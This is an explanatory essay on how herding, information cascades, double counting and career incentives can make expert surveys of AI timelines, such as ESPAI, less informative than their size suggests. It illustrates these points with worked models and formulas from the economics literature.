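# Detecting herding in expert forecasts of AI progress and risk

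## What herding is and why it matters for AI forecasts

Much of what governments and the public hear about when advanced AI will arrive comes from asking experts. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combined their answers into a single forecast, which gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

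If thousands of AI researchers give similar dates, their answers may be thousands of separate pieces of evidence or a few pieces repeated many times. Individual answers to the HLMI question in fact varied a good deal, but people quote the combined figure, and its reliability depends on how independent the answers were. Economists have studied the same problem for decades among stock analysts and macroeconomic forecasters, mostly under the name of herding.

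Three other sets of AI forecasts are relevant. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term questions) made forecasts alone and then in groups. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and see a running aggregate of everyone else's.

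### The terms, with one example

Suppose a forecaster's own evidence suggests that an AI milestone will be reached in 2035, but the forecasts others have already published average 2045. If she reports 2040, has she herded?

Her evidence consists of a private signal and common information. A private signal is evidence that only she has, such as an unpublished result from her laboratory. Common information is evidence that all the forecasters share, such as a benchmark score or a widely read report on computing costs. Common information makes forecasts resemble each other even when no one copies. The 2045 figure is the consensus, the mean or median of the forecasts that others have already made.

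Suppose a forecaster's own evidence points to 2035, the consensus is 2045, and she publishes 2040. It is sensible to give the consensus some weight, since the other forecasters presumably know something too. Herding means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own evidence supports when properly combined with what others' forecasts reveal. Anti-herding means reporting one further from the consensus than the combined evidence supports. Whether she has done either depends on how much weight the consensus deserves. If it deserves half the total weight, the combined evidence supports 2040 and she has reported honestly. If it deserves a quarter, the combined evidence supports mid-2037 and she has herded. If it deserves three quarters, the combined evidence supports mid-2042 and she has anti-herded.

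The right weight to give the consensus can even be zero. If the consensus rests entirely on the report about computing costs, which she already allowed for in arriving at 2035, she learns nothing from it, and any move towards it is herding.

Noise makes herding even harder to identify. It consists of differences between forecasts that reflect no evidence, such as those caused by rounding, misreading or careless answers. A forecaster whose evidence supports 2038 but who likes round numbers will also write 2040, which would look to an outsider like a move halfway to the consensus.

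Some researchers use "herding" more broadly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that the word has several meanings in economics. They call a group a herd if its members all act alike from some point on, even if they do so because everyone has worked out the correct answer. Under the narrow definition, a herder's report necessarily misstates what the evidence supports.

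### Why agreement alone proves little

Suppose a hundred forecasters answer a survey and most of their dates fall within five years of 2045. At least three processes could have produced this clustering.

The forecasters may share evidence: all hundred know the same trend in computing power, and each extrapolates it alone. Most of them may have copied: a handful of well-known people said 2045, and the rest, having no strong view, settled nearby. Or they may share a bias, because the wording of the question, or the sort of person who goes into AI research, pushes every answer the same way. (Wording is a real worry, since Grace and colleagues got systematically later dates from one version of their questions than from another.)

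Real surveys probably mix all three, and the proportions matter. Forecasters who share good evidence may well be right, but if their hundred answers all depend on one trend, a reader would learn more from examining that trend than from counting how many forecasters agree. If most forecasters copied others, the few original forecasts carry nearly all the evidence. A shared bias is worse, because it can mislead all the forecasters at once even if they never spoke to each other.

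Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote an older list of reasons why experts' judgments overlap: they work from roughly the same data, they have similar training, and they read each other's reports and discuss them openly. Only the last requires experts to know each other's views. Similar forecasts are therefore not enough to show that forecasters copied one another, since shared data and similar training can also produce them. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, therefore designed their test for herding among stock analysts to be robust to correlated information and to common shocks that no analyst foresaw.

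People who talk about AI timelines may be copying one another. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who state a date have formed an independent impression, meaning a view based on their own study of the arguments, setting aside what others believe. If so, everyone might be updating on everyone else when all the knowledge comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

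Clarke then ran a survey in which 91 users of two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. In the results, published as *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 model of AI timelines, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Taken at face value, this suggests more independence than originally suspected, but one commenter doubted the self-reports because people like to say that they have a view of their own. Anyone could respond to the survey, and forum users are a different population from the conference authors in ESPAI. The survey is decent evidence that some people defer to a few prominent forecasters, but it can't be used to estimate how many ESPAI respondents do.

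### Good for the forecaster, bad for the group

Deferring to others is not always a mistake. Suppose ten forecasters each have a private signal with a typical error (standard deviation) of ten years, and their errors are independent. If all ten report their own signals exactly, the average has a typical error of about 3.2 years.

Now suppose one of the ten forecasters reports first, and the other nine each see only that report before giving their own. Because the two signals are equally good, each of the nine reports the midpoint between the first forecast and their own signal. This is the right choice for each of them, and it reduces their typical error from ten years to about seven. But the first forecaster's error is now part of all ten reports. That one signal carries 55% of the weight in the average, and the average's typical error rises to 5.7 years, about the same as for the average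 of three independent forecasts.

Nobody in this example herded in the strict sense, but the group still lost information. A reader who saw ten fairly similar dates would probably feel reassured by them.

A reader who knew how far a forecaster had moved toward the consensus could work out the estimate her own evidence supported. If she reports 2040 and the reader knows she moved exactly halfway to a consensus of 2045, her own estimate must have been 2035. But people who read surveys hardly ever know how much weight a respondent gave to other views, or which views those were.

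Bikhchandani and colleagues call the harm an "adverse information externality", meaning that those who come later have less to learn from. It is worst in an information cascade, where people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their private signals, so later choices add no evidence. The conflict between individual and group also appears outside models. Da and Huang found in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* that seeing others' forecasts of company earnings made individuals more accurate but the consensus less accurate.

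### How many experts is a survey worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A standard measure of the information lost is therefore the effective number of experts, which is the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as reliable as the correlated group's.

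The formula takes two lines to derive. Let n forecasters make errors with the same variance, σ², and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two forecasters. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent forecasters of the same quality it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

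The effective number falls from n at r = 0 to 1 at r = 1. For any r above 0, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many people answer. For the 2,778 participants in ESPAI, it is about 20 at r = 0.05 and about 3.3 at r = 0.3.

| Forecasters | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 339 | 77 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 20 | 3.3 |

These correlations are illustrative and do not come from any measurement of AI researchers. Only 1,714 of the participants answered the HLMI question, but using that number in the formula changes almost nothing. The table shows how quickly extra respondents stop helping. At r = 0.05, going from 100 forecasters to 2,778 adds the equivalent of three independent experts. Broomell and Budescu cite a related 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that new experts add more if they lower the group's average correlation than if they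 are simply the most accurate individuals available.

The correlations between experts that Broomell and Budescu collect from other fields cannot supply a value for r, because they are correlations between judgments and the formula needs correlations between errors. The correlations are 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The judgments of two nearly perfect forecasters would have a correlation close to 1 across a run of questions because both were tracking the truth, and high agreement of that kind is no cause for alarm.

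One also can't estimate r from the answers to a single question. Each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. The individual parts spread out the histogram of answers, while the shared part shifts the whole histogram earlier or later by an amount nobody can determine until the outcome is known. If the typical error is 20 years and r is 0.3, the individual parts have a standard deviation of about 17 years. The usual calculation for 2,778 answers then gives a standard error of about four months, but the actual typical error of the average is about eleven years.

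A narrow confidence interval around a survey average is therefore easy to misread. Grace and colleagues explain that their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because they could estimate the average respondent's view more precisely with a larger sample, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. The interval does not measure how close the average prediction is to the truth.

Careless answers raise the effective number without making the survey more accurate. Suppose the shared error and the individual errors both have a standard deviation of ten years. Then r is 0.5, and the average of a very large survey is as accurate as the average of two independent experts. If noise triples the standard deviation of the individual errors, r falls to 0.1 and the effective number rises to ten. But the survey average still has a typical error of ten years, because averaging doesn't remove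 the shared error. It now matches the average of ten independent experts only because each expert is much less accurate. How widely the answers spread is therefore weak evidence of whether experts thought independently or copied each other.

Averaging does not remove a shared bias. The formula assumes that forecasters' errors average to zero over many questions, and Broomell and Budescu's model also assumes unbiased judges. If every respondent is biased toward dates ten years too late, the average of 2,778 answers will have the same bias, even with r = 0.

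The same arithmetic applies to methods as well as people, so three methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half independent ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates. They write that consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but they later warn that forecasting communities and AI labs "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors". The warning seems the better guide, because Cotra's model is one of the computing-based models in their review, and Cotra is also the person Clarke's respondents most often deferred to, apart from themselves. Everyone making forecasts in 2023 had also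 just watched the launch of ChatGPT.

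## Information cascades: how private evidence stops reaching the group

In an information cascade, none of what each forecaster privately knows reaches the group, whereas half of it still does when nine forecasters each move halfway towards a first report. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can start with the third person to speak.

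In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that may or may not be worth its cost. Guessing which of two answers is true is the same problem. Suppose that AI researchers take turns saying publicly whether HLMI will arrive by 2050, yes or no, and that the two answers are initially equally likely. Each researcher has a private signal that points to the right answer with probability p, and the signals err independently. Each researcher hears the earlier answers but doesn't see the signals behind them, and wants only to be right.

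### The first three answers

Suppose p is 0.7 and the first researcher's signal points to yes. By Bayes' rule, yes has a 70% chance of being right, so she says yes, and everyone listening can infer her signal.

The second researcher now has two signals. If his own also points to yes, the chance that yes is right is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, and he says yes. If his own points to no, the two signals cancel, which puts him back at 50%, and he tosses a coin.

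Suppose the third researcher has heard two yeses. The second yes is weaker evidence than the first, because it may have come from the coin. If yes is true, the chance of hearing two yeses was 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If no is true, it was 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Together these give yes a 75% chance before she consults her own signal. Suppose her signal points to no. The chance that yes is right is then

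0.595 × 0.3 / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57

So she says yes anyway. Because she would also have said yes if her signal had pointed that way, the others learn nothing about it from her answer. The fourth researcher knows this and faces the same decision she did, as does every later researcher, so they are in an information cascade.

If the second answer contradicts the first, the two signals must have differed, since a second researcher whose signal matched the first answer would have repeated it. The third researcher is then in the same position as the first. In general, a cascade begins as soon as one answer leads by two.

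Banerjee independently reached the same idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and gave a starker illustration. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and the prior odds favour restaurant A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine people have a signal that B is better, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels hers, so he goes by the prior odds and also chooses A. He would have chosen A whatever his signal, so the third person learns nothing from his choice, and all hundred end up in A. If the second person had followed his own signal to B, everyone after him would have gone there too.

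### How often a cascade is wrong

With p = 0.7, the first two answers start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they cancel and the next pair begins again from nothing. The chance that a long sequence ends in the correct cascade is therefore 0.595 / 0.79, or in general

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.7 this comes to 75.3%, so about a quarter of sequences settle on the wrong answer. The chance that no cascade has started after ten researchers is 0.21⁵, about 4 in 10,000, so nearly all sequences settle on an answer.

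Now give the same signals to 101 researchers who vote without hearing each other. The majority is wrong about 1.3 times in 100,000.

| Accuracy of one signal (p) | One person alone is wrong | Late speaker in a sequence is wrong | Majority of 101 blind votes is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 0.0013% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | under 0.0001% |

Hearing earlier speakers helps each person a little, but most of the group's private information is lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that people who see only earlier choices gain less than half as much as they would from seeing all the earlier signals, however accurate those signals are. When each signal is correct 70% of the time (p = 0.7), they gain about 18% as much.

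The order of speaking also matters. Two yes signals followed by two no signals produce a yes cascade, while the same four signals in the opposite order produce a no cascade. A slightly better-informed first speaker makes late speakers less accurate. If the first researcher's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second researcher defers to her even when his signal disagrees, and everybody after him does the same. Late speakers are then right 71% of the time instead of 75%, because they all rely on her signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy used by the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges voted in inverse order of seniority.

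Both 1992 papers also point to the simpler remedy of keeping early speakers from hearing each other. If the first eleven researchers at p = 0.7 answer independently, their majority is wrong only about 8% of the time, and everyone later can start from those eleven answers.

### A little news can break a cascade

A cascade of a thousand yeses is no better supported than a cascade of two, because the last 998 people would have said yes whatever their private signals were. This makes the cascade fragile. Suppose that after the thousandth yes, someone publishes evidence for no that is as reliable as one researcher's private signal. The probability that yes is correct falls from 75% to 57%. If the next speaker has a private no signal, it lowers the probability to 36%, and she says no. Her answer now depends on her signal, so others can learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that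 even public evidence slightly weaker than one private signal is enough to break a cascade.

They also simulated occasional releases of public evidence. With signals that are right 75% of the time and no public evidence, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release somewhere in the sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But weak public evidence that arrives before anyone has spoken can do harm, because it can set off a cascade at once, like the slightly better-informed first speaker.

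A cascade among AI forecasters would look settled for a while and then shift abruptly on modest news. When people agree because they fear punishment or ridicule, by contrast, each new adherent makes the agreement harder to disturb. An abrupt shift alone is weak evidence of a cascade, because big news also moves independent forecasters together. One would also have to show that the news was too small to justify the shift.

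### When people report a probability or a date

The cascade in this model arises largely because the researchers give only yes-or-no answers. Suppose they state probabilities instead. The first, with a yes signal, says 70%. The second, with a no signal, says 50%. The third can tell from the drop that the second had a no signal, and if she has one too, she says 30%. Each speaker multiplies the previous speaker's odds by 7/3 for a yes signal or 3/7 for a no signal, so later speakers can infer every signal. The 101st speaker's probability reflects all 101 signals and falls on the wrong side of 50% only 1.3 times in 100,000, the same error rate as the blind vote.

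The same applies to forecasts of dates. Suppose three equally well-informed forecasters have private estimates of 2035, 2045 and 2055. The first reports 2035, the second averages that with their own estimate and reports 2040, and the third averages all three estimates and reports 2045.

The last report in such a sequence already contains all the evidence, so it is more accurate than the average of all the reports. Averaging 2035, 2040 and 2045, for example, gives 2040, which puts far too much weight on the first forecaster's signal.

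Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, worked out when a sequence of choices is sure to converge on the best one. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' summary, wrong cascades are always possible when people choose among separate options. They generally disappear when people can choose anywhere on a continuous scale and a small change in a person's evidence produces a small change in what she reports.

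The second condition can fail, as it does in Banerjee's formal model, where the options form a continuous line but only one point earns a reward. Someone who sees an earlier person choose a point has some chance of winning by copying it exactly, but would lose that chance by moving even slightly towards her own signal. So people copy exactly, and wrong cascades return. A prize for naming the exact year in which HLMI arrives, with nothing for near misses, would create the same conditions.

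Rounding can have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues work through a case in which the penalty for a stated probability is its squared distance from the truth, which is 0 or 1. If signals are right 70% of the time and people can choose only 0 or 1, the first person follows her signal, at an expected penalty of 0.3, and reveals it. If they can also choose one half, that option has an expected penalty of only 0.25, so she picks it whatever her signal. Everyone after her does the same, and the group ends up worse off than it was with two options. Five options do much better than three. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 evenly spaced options do no better than three, because each signal is too weak to move anyone to the next option.

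Weak evidence is common in forecasts of catastrophic risk. A researcher may find evidence that justifies raising a 5% estimate to 6%. If she thinks in steps of five points, she will say 5%, and nobody else will learn that she found anything.

The large surveys and Metaculus mostly ask for probabilities or dates, so a strict cascade need not form there, even where people can see a running aggregate. In the yes-or-no model, a cascade can form even if people see only an aggregate, because each speaker needs to know only how far one answer leads the other. Cascades are more plausible when researchers express their views more coarsely in public, such as by signing an open letter or describing their timelines as "short". Someone who looks only at the signatures can't tell a confident signatory from one who followed two colleagues.

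### Noisy reports slow learning down

Real reports contain noise, so even when they are fine-grained, readers can't precisely reconstruct the private signals behind them. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, Vives showed in the 1990s that this noise can make learning very slow, though it never completely stops.

A simple version shows why. Let T be the evidence already public, measured in independent private signals. A new forecaster with one signal of her own gives it a weight of 1/(1 + T) and gives the rest to the public evidence. Her report also contains some noise, whose standard deviation is a fraction s of the typical error in a private signal. To recover her signal, a reader has to subtract the public part and multiply what remains by 1 + T, which multiplies the noise as well. Her report therefore adds only

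1 / (1 + s²(1 + T)²)

of a signal to the public evidence. The more people already know, the less weight she gives her own signal, and the more easily noise drowns it.

If signals have a typical error of ten years and the noise is five years, s is 0.5. The first report is then worth 0.8 of a signal, and the tenth is worth less than 0.2.

| Number of reports | Worth in independent signals, each forecaster having seen the earlier reports | Worth in independent signals, all forecasters blind |
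|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 9 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 800 |

In the long run, T grows roughly with the cube root of the number of reports, so having ten times as many forecasters only slightly more than doubles what the group knows. Both columns assume that private errors are independent, and shared errors would lower the values in both.

Every forecaster in this example weighs the evidence perfectly, and none is in a cascade. An outside observer might still mistake the example for one. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an earlier review by Gale for the point that very slow learning can look the same as learning that has stopped.

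### Counting one source several times

All these calculations assume that people know how earlier speakers arrived at their views, but often they don't. Suppose a report on computing costs contains evidence that should raise a reader's probability of HLMI by 2050 from 50% to 70%. Three researchers read it, have no other evidence, and each say 70%. A fourth person hears all three and takes them for independent judges, so she multiplies their three odds of 7 to 3 together and arrives at 93%. If she then reads the report herself and counts it as a fourth source, she reaches 97%, though the evidence still supports only 70%.

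*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models naive forecasters who treat every earlier forecast as if it reflected only that person's private signal, overlooking that earlier forecasters also used the forecasts before theirs. The first two people make no error. The third picks up the first person's signal from both earlier forecasts, so she counts it twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. From the second person onwards, the first signal gets half the total weight in each forecast.

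This happens even though people report full probabilities. Suppose signals can have any strength, but here each would move a forecast from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The first signal favours yes and the rest favour no. The first person says 70% and the second, correctly, says 50%. The third should say 30%, but she counts the first signal twice and says 50%. Everyone after her also says 50%, however many more signals favour no. After ten people, the combined evidence supports a probability of about 0.1%.

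Confidence is where naive forecasters differ most from rational ones. In a rational cascade people know that they know little: at p = 0.7 they are right 75% of the time and 75% sure. Eyster and Rabin show that, if two answers start out equally likely, a rational person can be 99% sure of the wrong one at most about 1% of the time, whatever she has seen others do. Naive forecasters have no such protection. In the simulations Eyster and Rabin ran, with signals of varying strength, 11% of naive sequences had reached a probability of 5% or less for the true answer by the tenth person. For rational forecasters the figure was 0.2%. They also prove that naive beliefs end up at complete certainty, right or wrong. (Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in that proof and closed it without changing the result.)

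To avoid the mistake, a forecaster has to imitate others less than she might expect. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) summarise later work by Eyster and Rabin, which found that rational people in nearly all settings should follow others only to a limited extent, because earlier imitation means that the crowd's actions repeat much of the same information. Sometimes they should even move away from what an earlier person did, to correct for having already counted that person.

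Double counting looks like a more serious worry for AI forecasts than the strict cascade. It requires only a few widely read sources and readers who lose track of who relied on them, whereas the cascade requires coarse choices and a strict order of speaking. How often AI researchers double count is an empirical question.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt devised the standard laboratory version of a cascade in 1997. They picked one of two urns at random without telling the participants which. One urn held two-thirds light balls and the other two-thirds dark. Each participant in turn drew a ball, looked at it in private, put it back and guessed the urn. Everyone learned the guess but not the colour of the ball, so the colour was a private signal with p = 2/3. Correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses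 made one possible.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and again saw substantial cascades when they added a version that paid people for agreeing with others. People with experience in the field seem susceptible too. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade sometimes followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals.

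Identical guesses are not enough to show that a cascade has formed. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) therefore measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices, to find out whether a different signal would have changed those choices. Surveys of AI researchers rarely include a comparable measure.

Experiments suggest that people follow others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 information cascade experiments. In most cases where participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, they didn't. The average participant gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

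That estimate was probably too pessimistic. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, objected that he had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters had fixed it and told the participants. They repeated the analysis with the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, and found a much smaller bias towards one's own signal. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where it paid to do so, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They switched once their own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with his 68%, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned.

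This bias hurts the individual but helps the group, because a person who sticks to her own signal reveals it to the others. AI researchers may not share it, though. Participants in these experiments generally knew how reliable the signals were. A researcher who disagrees with a famous forecaster doesn't have that information and may reasonably suspect that the forecaster knows more.

The laboratory results also give little evidence about double counting, because Weizsäcker's threshold measures how people weigh their own signal against everyone else's combined. A researcher who trusts her own judgment too much can still count the same influential report more than once. Eyster and Rabin argue that the experimental literature may have overemphasized this comparison, since what the group eventually learns depends more on how people weigh others' signals against each other.

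## Incentives to move towards or away from the consensus

People in a cascade say what they believe, and so do the naive forecasters who count one report several times. But a forecaster's career, rivals or colleagues can also give them a reason to publish a date they don't believe.

The same example applies to several models. Suppose that the information all AI forecasters share, including last year's consensus, points to HLMI in 2045, with a typical error of ten years. One forecaster also has an equally reliable private signal that points to 2035, so her honest forecast is 2040. The other forecasters have private signals of the same quality, with independent errors.

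### Reputation: being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may ignore what they privately know and copy each other's investments to protect their reputations. In their model, two managers decide one after the other, and neither knows whether they are able. Only an able manager's signal carries information. The managers care only about their employers' opinion of them, which employers revise after seeing both decisions and the outcome. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers' signals are correlated, so able managers tend to be right or wrong together.

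Suppose two AI researchers say in turn whether HLMI will arrive by 2050, and the two answers start out equally likely. Half of all researchers are able. The able ones all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. If evaluators take both answers at face value, they will eventually put the chance that the second researcher is able at one of four values:

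| | First researcher was right | First researcher was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second researcher was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second researcher was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Being wrong alone cuts the second researcher's reputation from 50% to 13%, but being wrong along with the first researcher cuts it by only four points. Suppose he says yes and her own signal points to no. She thinks the two answers are equally likely, so contradicting him would leave her with an expected reputation of 33%. If evaluators know that she would copy him whatever her signal, they learn nothing from her answer and her reputation stays at 50%, so she copies him. She would still do so if her own evidence were a little stronger than his, which is herding in the strict sense.

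Researchers who want to look able may copy each other even if able people's signals aren't correlated. Scharfstein and Stein thought the correlation was essential, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually isn't. The original result depended on the two answers starting out equally likely. If one answer starts out slightly more likely and the first researcher endorses it, the second will copy her even when their signals are independent. To look able, the second researcher gives the answer more likely to prove right, and after the first endorsement that is the endorsed answer, even if her own signal points the other way. The outcome looks just like an information cascade. If able people's signals are also correlated, she has a further reason to copy.

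Researchers behave differently when they know how good they are. In the example, suppose a researcher has private reasons to put the probability that she is highly able above two thirds, while evaluators still put it at 50%. She will no longer copy the first researcher, because contradicting him now signals her ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that some weaker researchers then contradict him too, without the evidence to justify it, which results in anti-herding.

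The reputational model also applies to forecasts of dates. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) considers forecasters who want to seem well informed and evaluators who expect honest reports. If the forecaster in the 2045 example honestly reports 2040, evaluators can work out that her signal was 2035. But her own best guess is 2040, so she expects a signal of 2035 to look about five years too early. She would rather evaluators think her signal was 2040, so she reports mid-2042, halfway between 2040 and the consensus.

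Shading works only if evaluators take the forecaster's report at face value. If they expect shading, they will correct for it, which gives her a reason to shade further, and precise honest reports become impossible to sustain. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013), she can then credibly convey only the direction of her signal, such as "earlier than 2045". Her forecast is vague but not biased towards the consensus. A researcher who tells the public only that her timelines are "short" may be in this position.

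Real evaluators may be closer to the trusting kind. In a laboratory experiment on reputation, evaluators had difficulty learning how reporters behaved (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023, *Looking into crystal balls*). Misreporting was common even where the theory allowed for honest reporting, but reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain.

That last result should be good news for AI forecasts, since the arrival of HLMI is very uncertain. But Nunnari also says, in Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, that experts have a strong incentive to be truthful when their reputations depend heavily on how accurate they later prove. Forecasts of HLMI may not be checked for decades, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, no expert has a track record on the question. Marinovic and colleagues consider the extreme case in which nobody ever observes the outcome and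 forecasters who don't know their own ability care only about reputation. The forecasters then all repeat what everyone already believed, which is 2045 in the example.

The prediction can reverse if forecasters do know how good their information is. Marinovic and colleagues describe a model by Prendergast and Stole in which evaluators see people's decisions but not the outcome, and people exaggerate because a bold decision suggests precise information. So when the outcome is distant, AI researchers could either herd or anti-herd, depending on how much they know about their own forecasting ability. They have had little chance to learn how well they forecast, which makes herding somewhat more plausible.

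### Contests: being right alone

Now suppose the forecasters compete for a prize, which goes to whoever comes closest and is split among any who tie. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume a very large number of forecasters who all report at once. Each cares about both the chance that her date is right and how many others will share the prize if it is.

Honest forecasts cluster near 2045 because everyone gives the common information some weight. If all her rivals are honest, the forecaster with the 2035 signal does best by reporting 2035. Her chance of being exactly right is 22% lower than at her honest forecast of 2040, but 31% fewer people would share the prize. Once her rivals exaggerate too, the outlying dates become more crowded and she gains less by exaggerating. In equilibrium, everyone puts a weight of about 62% on their own signal, instead of the honest 50%, and she reports late 2038.

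The prize for the best forecast can be public attention rather than money. Marinovic and colleagues note that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of this attention, so being second best is worth much less than being best. They modelled reputation and competition together and found that forecasters report honestly only if the two incentives exactly cancel. When they fitted the model to forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004, they estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27%, about twice the 13% that was warranted.

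That suggests competition outweighed reputation, but other explanations fit the same numbers. Marinovic and colleagues concede that overconfident forecasters would also give their own information too much weight, and that the estimate of exaggeration would be too high if forecasters started from different beliefs. Both problems seem at least as serious for AI, where researchers disagree about which trends matter.

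### Rewards for agreement

Some forecasters gain just from having forecasts close to other people's. A researcher whose date is far from her colleagues' may have to defend it repeatedly. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this kind of reward, though its subject is financial markets and central banks.

Let x be the true date and a the date a forecaster reports. Her loss is

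(1 − r)(a − x)² + r × (average squared distance between a and everyone else's report)

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to agreement. (Morris and Shin also subtract the group's average distance, but one person in a large group can't affect that.) Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

a = (1 − r) × (her belief about x) + r × (the average report she expects)

Suppose r is one half. Her belief is 2040. To predict the average report, she reasons that other people's signals will centre on the true date, which she takes to be about 2040. If the others honestly combine those signals with the common information, their reports will average mid-2042. She should therefore report the midpoint between 2040 and mid-2042, which is early 2041. But the others want agreement too, so they will also move closer to 2045, and she has to follow. The process settles at a report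 of about 2041.7. In general, if p is the precision of a private signal (one divided by its error variance) and c the precision of the common information, the weight on the private signal is

(1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + c)

When private and common information are equally precise, the weight on private information is one half at r = 0, a third at r = 0.5 and a sixth at r = 0.8. Forecasters in this model give common information too much weight because it helps them predict both the date and what other people will say. They don't have to see anyone else's forecast to do this, so collecting answers blind, which prevents cascades, doesn't remove the incentive as long as forecasters expect someone to compare their answers later.

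Morris and Shin also solved the reverse case, in which people gain by differing from the group. People in that case put too much weight on their private signals, much as they do in a contest.

All these incentives make individual forecasts less accurate, but they affect the average differently:

| Incentive | Her report | Typical error of one forecast (years) | Typical error of the average of a very large group (years) |
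|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | 2040.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Reputation, trusting evaluators | 2042.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Agreement, r = 0.5 | 2041.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Winner-takes-all contest | 2038.8 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Averaging forecasts cancels errors in private signals but not errors in the information forecasters share. Even when forecasters report their beliefs honestly, the average therefore gives too much weight to the shared information. Some anti-herding makes the average more accurate by reducing that weight. Gemmi and Valchev (*Biased Surveys*, 2023) estimate that incentives to stand out make the consensus of American economic forecasters 30% to 100% more precise than the average of their true beliefs would be. These incentives also make the forecasters appear to disagree more than they do.

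### What full distributions reveal

AI surveys often ask for more than a single date. ESPAI, for instance, asks each respondent for three points on a probability distribution. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jia, Keppo and Satopää, 2023) extends Morris and Shin's model to experts who report a whole distribution.

Each expert reports the mean and variance of a normal distribution. A logarithmic score measures accuracy by how much probability the expert gave to what happened. The penalty for disagreeing is how much worse that score would be, on average, if the other experts' distributions were correct. As before, r is the weight on agreement.

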